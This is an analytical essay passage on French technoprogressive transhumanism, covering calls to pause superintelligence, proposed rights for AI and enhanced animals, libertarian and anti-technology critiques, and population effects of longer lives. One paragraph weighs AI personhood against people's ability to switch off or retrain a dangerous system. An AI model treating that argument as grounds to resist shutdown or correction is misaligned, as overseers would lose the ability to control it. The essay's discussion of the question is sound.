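AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that in October 2025 more than 700 people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in". Superintelligence is AI that can outsmart humans. The signatories included Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published their letter. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international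 effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The 2025 appeal makes public buy-in a condition, which brings it close to the Declaration's commitment to democracy. Its remedy is much stricter, because the Declaration's signatories asked for good regulation and wide access and did not propose to ban any technology. In a legal commentary on the appeal, the French site DDG says a ban would require an independent scientific body to verify safety, a citizen consultation or legislative mandate to establish public consent, and monitoring of the computing power used to train the most powerful models. Technoprogressives could adopt these measures without accepting a complete ban. The measures would specify who regulates and how, which the Declaration does not. The 2026 letter is closest to the Declaration's clause on transnational cooperation.

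It is unclear whether Coeurnelle or the association supports either appeal. His commitment to ageing research may give him a reason to hesitate, because if ageing kills as many people as he estimates, even a short delay to a treatment would lead to many deaths. But he did not use his estimate to argue against slowing AI, and a ban on superintelligence would still let researchers use existing systems to search for drugs.

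### Rights for persons "human or not"

The Declaration's signatories want to expand rights to "all persons, human or not", without defining "person". The phrase could cover AI systems, but also great apes or enhanced animals.

The Strasbourg branch took up both possibilities in 2026. AFT-Technoprog's *Café-Débat : L’être humain face aux nouvelles formes de conscience* announced a debate on 14 March led by Augustin Frey-Trapp, a secondary-school pupil who had published a manifesto for equality between humans and AI in June 2025. The organisers asked how humanity could avoid repeating its past wrongs through technology, probably meaning slavery and other cases in which people denied that others counted. For May, AFT-Technoprog's *Café débat : Le transanimalisme* announced a talk by Frey-Trapp on enhancing animals. These invitations don't make his manifesto the association's policy.

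If an AI system can suffer, the fact that it runs on silicon is a poor reason to ignore its suffering. This supports protecting it from cruelty, but equality with humans goes further and is difficult to combine with democracy. If an AI system had a vote and could copy itself, its owner could create a million voters overnight. A democracy could still forbid people to mistreat conscious AI without giving every copy a vote.

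Rights for AI systems could also conflict with safety. To reduce existential risk, people need to be able to switch off or retrain a dangerous AI system. If that system is a person, switching it off may resemble killing, and retraining it may resemble indoctrination. Without a reliable way to tell whether a system is conscious, people could seriously wrong it by refusing it rights, or give up control for nobody's benefit by granting them. The signatories want both wider rights and lower risk, but they don't say which should come first when the two conflict. Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by forbidding companies to build systems that might be conscious until there is a better way to tell, but the Declaration contains no limit of that kind on AI development.

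## How do technoprogressives answer libertarians and critics of technology?

Technoprogressives argue with libertarian transhumanists, who want enhancement but distrust public control of it, and with critics of technology, who reject both enhancement and the industrial system that would supply it. Coeurnelle seems to like arguing with opponents. He told Dorthe in 2014 that he was sometimes more at ease with them, because he could score points and perhaps win over a few listeners. He and Roux devoted more than twenty pages of *Technoprog* to critics, but most of the known replies outside that book are Roux's or the association's.

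### The libertarian case

Libertarian transhumanists argue that trying an unproven therapy should be an adult's own choice, which neither officials nor a majority of voters can forbid, because that adult bears most of the risk. Max More expressed this attitude in *A Letter to Mother Nature*, presented at an Extropian conference in Berkeley in 1999. As Dorthe recounts, More thanks nature for its work, complains that much of it is poor and proposes seven amendments to the human constitution. He refuses to tolerate "the tyranny of aging and death" and wants people to choose their own bodily form.

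Markets might also bring treatments sooner. Many companies can test rival ideas at once, whereas a public programme may put most of its money into the wrong one. A libertarian could use Coeurnelle's estimate that ageing kills about 40 million people a year to argue against slow regulation. A drug that prevented 1% of those deaths would save 400,000 people for each year it arrived earlier.

The argument about price is that early buyers pay for what everyone gets later. Suppose a company spends €1 billion developing a therapy that then costs €50 per patient to make. With 10,000 patients, it must charge each of them about €100,000 to break even. With 10 million, it can charge €150. Coeurnelle uses similar reasoning when he compares future therapies to smartphones. But these are the lowest prices the company could charge without losing money, and a company with a patent and no rivals has little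 reason to charge so little.

### Where Roux and the libertarians part

Roux faulted the first transhumanists for individualism and for neglecting health, the environment and fairness. In his 2017 talk, he also accepted critics' frequent prediction that enhancement could divide humanity into unequal tiers. He said that new technology in a very unequal society is likely to strengthen the people who already have power. He said this has been true of technology throughout history, so he saw it as a reason to change society rather than to give up on enhancement.

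The charge of neglect is about what the early transhumanists cared about, but a libertarian can care about the poor and still believe that markets serve them best. A better reply is that waiting for prices to fall does more harm with some products than with others. Someone who gets a smartphone ten years late loses little, but an 85-year-old may not live until a therapy becomes cheap. The advantages of early access can also compound. If a drug improved memory, its first users could get better jobs and then afford the next drug before anyone else.

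Technoprogressives and libertarians agree on a good deal. Roux hopes that people will be free to acquire new senses, merge their bodies with devices or change gender, which is close to More's wish for bodily self-determination. The two groups also seem to agree on faster drug approval, since the Declaration's signatories ask for it and libertarians generally want less regulation, but Roux's call for more risk studies limits this agreement.

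Technoprogressives and libertarians disagree about who should pay and who should regulate. If a clinic offered an untested gene therapy to a rich 70-year-old, a consistent libertarian would allow the sale as long as the buyer understood the risk, and would leave the courts to deal with fraud or negligence afterwards. Roux would want a public authority to see risk studies first. If the therapy worked, the libertarian would expect other patients to pay for it themselves or through private insurance, while technoprogressives would want public insurance to cover it.

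Few people fit the libertarian label exactly. Roux notes that even Natasha Vita-More denies that Max More is a libertarian. In France, the association's most public quarrel with the right wing of the movement was with Laurent Alexandre, a doctor who wants people to enhance themselves to compete with AI. Dorthe describes Alexandre's convictions as liberal or even neoliberal, although Alexandre also calls for regulation. When Roux introduced him at one of the association's conferences in 2011, he said Alexandre had written the book he would have liked to write himself. The association's leaders put up with Alexandre's provocations for years because he brought so much attention to transhumanism. They broke with him in March 2018, after he urged in the magazine *L'Express* that gifted women have more children. In a statement, they called his message elitist and aggressive and asked the media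 to stop treating him as a voice of transhumanism. The episode suggests that the association is sincerely committed to equality, but that its leaders were slow to act on that commitment when publicity was at stake.

### The Primevère affair

Critics of technology object to the technoprogressives' whole project. In 2016, the organisers of Primevère, the French ecological fair, withdrew an invitation for Coeurnelle to speak after some of these critics protested. The fair's programme had promised a much longer and healthier life that would also be peaceful, happy and respectful of the environment, thanks to science and not in spite of it.

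This account comes from an essay TomJo wrote that October for Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French collective that campaigns against industrial technology. TomJo cites an earlier text by the collective as the source and doesn't give the organisers' reasons. Neither Coeurnelle nor the association is known to have replied.

The collective's other writing helps explain the protesters' hostility to a mere talk. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Transhumanisme et cannibalisme* calls transhumanism a project of "anthropocide", the killing of humanity, and complains that people now treat it, at best, as something to regulate, like drug trafficking. Technoprogressives offer regulation as a compromise, but the collective thinks that even debating how to regulate enhancement concedes too much. The weakness of this position is that it kept visitors to the fair from hearing Coeurnelle and judging for themselves.

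### TomJo's three charges

TomJo sets the libertarians aside early in the essay and concentrates on technoprogressives, the left-wing transhumanists, because they are the ones who might win over Greens. Much of the essay's evidence nevertheless comes from people outside the association, such as the philosophers Peter Singer and David Pearce.

In an essay, TomJo accuses technoprogressives of blaming social problems on a lack of empathy and ignoring class interests. TomJo cites proposals to make people kinder with drugs or genetic changes, and replies that owners, politicians and administrators act rationally in their own interest, so the remedy is to overthrow them rather than improve their morals. The essay's evidence from Coeurnelle and Roux is a sentence in *Technoprog* about wanting less suffering and more pleasure, above all for others. That sentence expresses a wish that most people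 share and contains no claim about what causes injustice.

Roux came closer to the view that TomJo attacks a few months later. He told his 2017 audience that the human brain has not changed in 200,000 years and that its aggression, possessiveness and limited empathy suit the Stone Age. Without better moral dispositions, Roux said, perhaps nothing fundamental will ever change and revolutions will only repeat themselves. He called this a hypothesis that scientists would have to test, and he insisted that new methods do not replace education, law or political action. This partly answers the charge. But a factory owner who became kinder would still have competitors who paid low wages, so moral enhancement would achieve little unless it also led people to change the rules.

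The charge fits one remark by Coeurnelle that TomJo doesn't quote. Dorthe reports that, at the end of *Et si on arrêtait de vieillir!*, Coeurnelle wrote that the goal of a much longer life could unite the vast majority of people across ethnic, political, linguistic and social barriers. People may well share that goal, but they would still have conflicting interests. For example, a patient and a company with a patent can both want a therapy to exist and still disagree about its price.

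TomJo's second charge, which rests only on Roux's words, is that technoprogressives would adapt people to a damaged world instead of repairing it. In an April 2016 article, Roux suggested that people should learn to adapt to the new conditions of life on Earth, and wrote that in the short or medium term human beings seemed to him far more malleable than the planet. TomJo calls this submission disguised as technical ambition and places it in the tradition of social Darwinism, in which the weak are left to die. The quoted passages don't support the link to social Darwinism, since Roux wants enhancement to be open to everyone.

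The rest of the objection is harder to dismiss. Adapting to climate change does not rule out limiting it, and governments already try to do both. But Roux's comparison is technically doubtful, because engineers know how to replace a coal-fired power station, while nobody knows how to give a population bodies that tolerate much greater heat. Polluters could also use talk of malleable humans to shift the burden of their pollution onto everyone else's bodies.

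The most extreme proposal of this kind came from outside the association. In 2012 the philosophers Matthew Liao, Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache discussed medical changes that would reduce people's effect on the climate, including drugs that would put them off meat. They also calculated that making Americans 15 centimetres shorter would cut men's body mass by 21 percent and women's by 25 percent. They wanted such changes to be voluntary, and Sandberg later told Dorthe that the paper was partly ironic.

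Le Dévédec (2021), in *Sans limites*, makes a related objection to transhumanism as a whole. He sees it as typical of capitalist societies to constantly push back human limits so that people can keep up with an accelerating world.

The association generally answers that it takes the environment seriously. Roux says the association wants to put environmental questions back at the centre of transhumanism, and its Strasbourg branch says it takes care not to neglect them. In his fieldwork, however, Dorthe found that transhumanist activists seldom discussed ecology and showed little interest in it. Coeurnelle, with his decades in Green politics, is probably an exception.

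TomJo's final charge is that transhumanists confuse technical progress with social progress. This misdescribes what technoprogressives say. The Declaration distinguishes the two in its commitment to democracy, and Roux does so in warning about who gains from new technology. The charge is fairer if it means that technoprogressives discuss technical progress in more detail than social progress, since Coeurnelle's plan for clinical trials is far more detailed than the Declaration's clause on a guaranteed income.

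### Would longer lives mean too many people?

According to TomJo, French technoprogressives also argue that people who live longer have fewer children, so longer lives need not overcrowd the planet. TomJo quotes this without naming an author, so it can't be attributed to Coeurnelle. TomJo objects that life expectancy rose in the twentieth century along with wars, ecological disasters and weapons of mass destruction. This objection addresses a different claim, which TomJo attributes to Humanity+, that long-lived people would behave more responsibly, and has no bearing on how many children they would have.

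Simple arithmetic gives the size of the problem. In a stable population without migration, where births and deaths balance, the number of people equals yearly births multiplied by life expectancy:

- With 700,000 births a year and a life expectancy of 80, the population is 56 million.
- With the same births and a life expectancy of 120, it is 84 million.
- To keep the population at 56 million with a life expectancy of 120, births must fall to about 467,000 a year, or by a third.

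The increase is large, but it happens only once. If births stay at 700,000, the population stops growing when it reaches 84 million.

A sudden increase in lifespan would make the population grow for decades, even if births fell. Suppose, to simplify, that everyone used to die at exactly 80 and a therapy suddenly lets everyone reach 120. Nobody would die for the next 40 years. If births fell by a third on the first day, the population would still grow to about 75 million before shrinking, and it would return to 56 million only after 120 years. If the therapy arrived gradually, the population would rise more slowly.

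The technoprogressives are right that people tend to have fewer children in countries where people live long. But the usual explanations are better child survival, more education and paid work for women, and access to contraception. A treatment that extends life from 80 to 120 years changes none of these. It might even raise the number of births if it also let women have children at 60.

Low birth rates could still solve the problem for other reasons. With 1.4 children per woman, roughly the recent average in the European Union, each generation is about a third smaller than the one before. Births would fall by the required third in about 30 years, and would keep falling if women kept having so few children. Longer lives would then slow a population decline that many governments already worry about. In countries where women have four or five children each, the same therapy would add to rapid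 growth. The technoprogressive claim is thus a reasonable forecast for Europe, but not for countries with high birth rates.

The dispute also assumes that such long lives are possible. *Transhumanisme*, an article in CNRS Le journal, the magazine of France's national research organisation, dismisses such transhumanist promises as fantasy but sees serious hope for healthier ageing. If people stayed healthy for longer but still died at about the same age, the population would hardly change.

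### Does enhancement serve the ideology of work?

In *Le transhumanisme au service de l’idéologie du travail*, published in the journal *Politique et Sociétés* in 2024, Guillaume Fauvel argues that enhancement would make people better workers rather than freer ones. He takes the phrase "ideology of work" from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who used it for the belief that work is the highest value in life. The argument runs as follows:

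1. Employers now depend less on simple, repetitive tasks and more on workers' ability to learn, innovate and adapt.
2. Workers therefore have to keep improving themselves, in their free time as well as at work, and come to see themselves as capital to invest in.
3. Enhancement extends this effort to the body and the brain.
4. Companies then profit twice, from the more productive work and from selling people the means to become more productive.
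5. People who hope to transform themselves through technology stop trying to transform society through politics.

Fauvel criticizes transhumanism in general, and his main examples are Max More, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google. He doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, because people could direct technology to other ends. Coeurnelle's supporters should take seriously his point that people could live longer and become less free at the same time.

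Technoprogressives can point to the guaranteed income in reply. In January 2018, a member reviewed Laurent Alexandre's book on AI on the association's website. In the review, which Dorthe quotes, he urged readers to become transhuman out of curiosity and not out of fear of competition.

These replies do not remove the pressure that Fauvel describes. A guaranteed income keeps someone who refuses enhancement out of poverty, but they could still lose a promotion to a colleague who accepts it. If every candidate for a job took a drug that improved concentration, none would gain an advantage, and all would bear the cost and the side effects. A law could forbid employers to require enhancement or ask about it, much as sports authorities ban doping. The Declaration contains no such rule, and adding one would make the technoprogressive answer much stronger.

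### The appeal to human nature

Bioconservatives appeal to human nature or dignity, but, as Dorthe observed, transhumanists often call all their opponents bioconservatives, which leads them to answer the wrong argument. TomJo's essay does end by appealing to human nature, with a call to remain "humans of animal origin". But the charge about class interests would hold even if human nature did not exist.

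The association denies that there is a fixed human nature to violate. It says, in a statement reproduced in Live Forever Club's *AFT*, that the human being is "neither fixed nor predetermined" and that human identity depends on what people want to make of it. It presents this view as the continuation of humanism. Transhumanists often add that people have always changed themselves with tools, from fire and clothing to medicine.

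This is a good answer to the claim that human beings have never changed. But it doesn't show that any particular change would be good, because people have also used technology to make themselves crueller and less free. A bioconservative can drop the claim that human nature is fixed and still argue that some features of human life, such as the dependence of parents and children on each other, are worth keeping.

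Whether human nature is fixed also matters for the rights of AI, as AFT-Technoprog's *Café-Débat* of March 2026 shows with the pupil who wants equality between humans and AI. A bioconservative could object that dignity belongs to human beings as such. Someone who denies that there is a fixed human nature can't reply by pointing to the human species, and needs another basis for rights, such as the capacity to suffer. TomJo's essay objects to this too, arguing that a hungry cat that miaows is not just transmitting data as an electronic device does, so the fact that a machine communicates does not show that it feels anything. This argument separates living beings from machines rather than humans from everything else, and technoprogressives could accept it as a warning without giving up their view of human nature.

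Another objection, also aimed at transhumanism in general, concerns the movement's origins. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Entretien avec Le Comptoir* (2018) points out that the biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed the name "transhumanism" in 1957, was a eugenicist, and argues that he kept the project and changed the label. Using the word today does not commit anyone to Huxley's views, and when the association broke with Laurent Alexandre, it publicly rejected the idea that clever people should have more children. But Roux also hopes that technology will reduce physical and cognitive inequalities at birth. If doctors did this by selecting or editing embryos, technoprogressives would need to explain how their policy differed from eugenics.

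Technoprogressives would naturally answer that nobody would be forced to take part. That protects parents from the state, but parents would still be choosing for their children. The philosopher Luc Ferry writes that "we" should direct our own evolution, and TomJo raises a similar problem by asking whether "we" means the people or the technocrats who govern them. Technoprogressives would say the people, through democratic institutions. Future children have no vote, so a cautious rule would allow only changes that almost anyone would be glad to have inherited, such as resistance to a serious disease.
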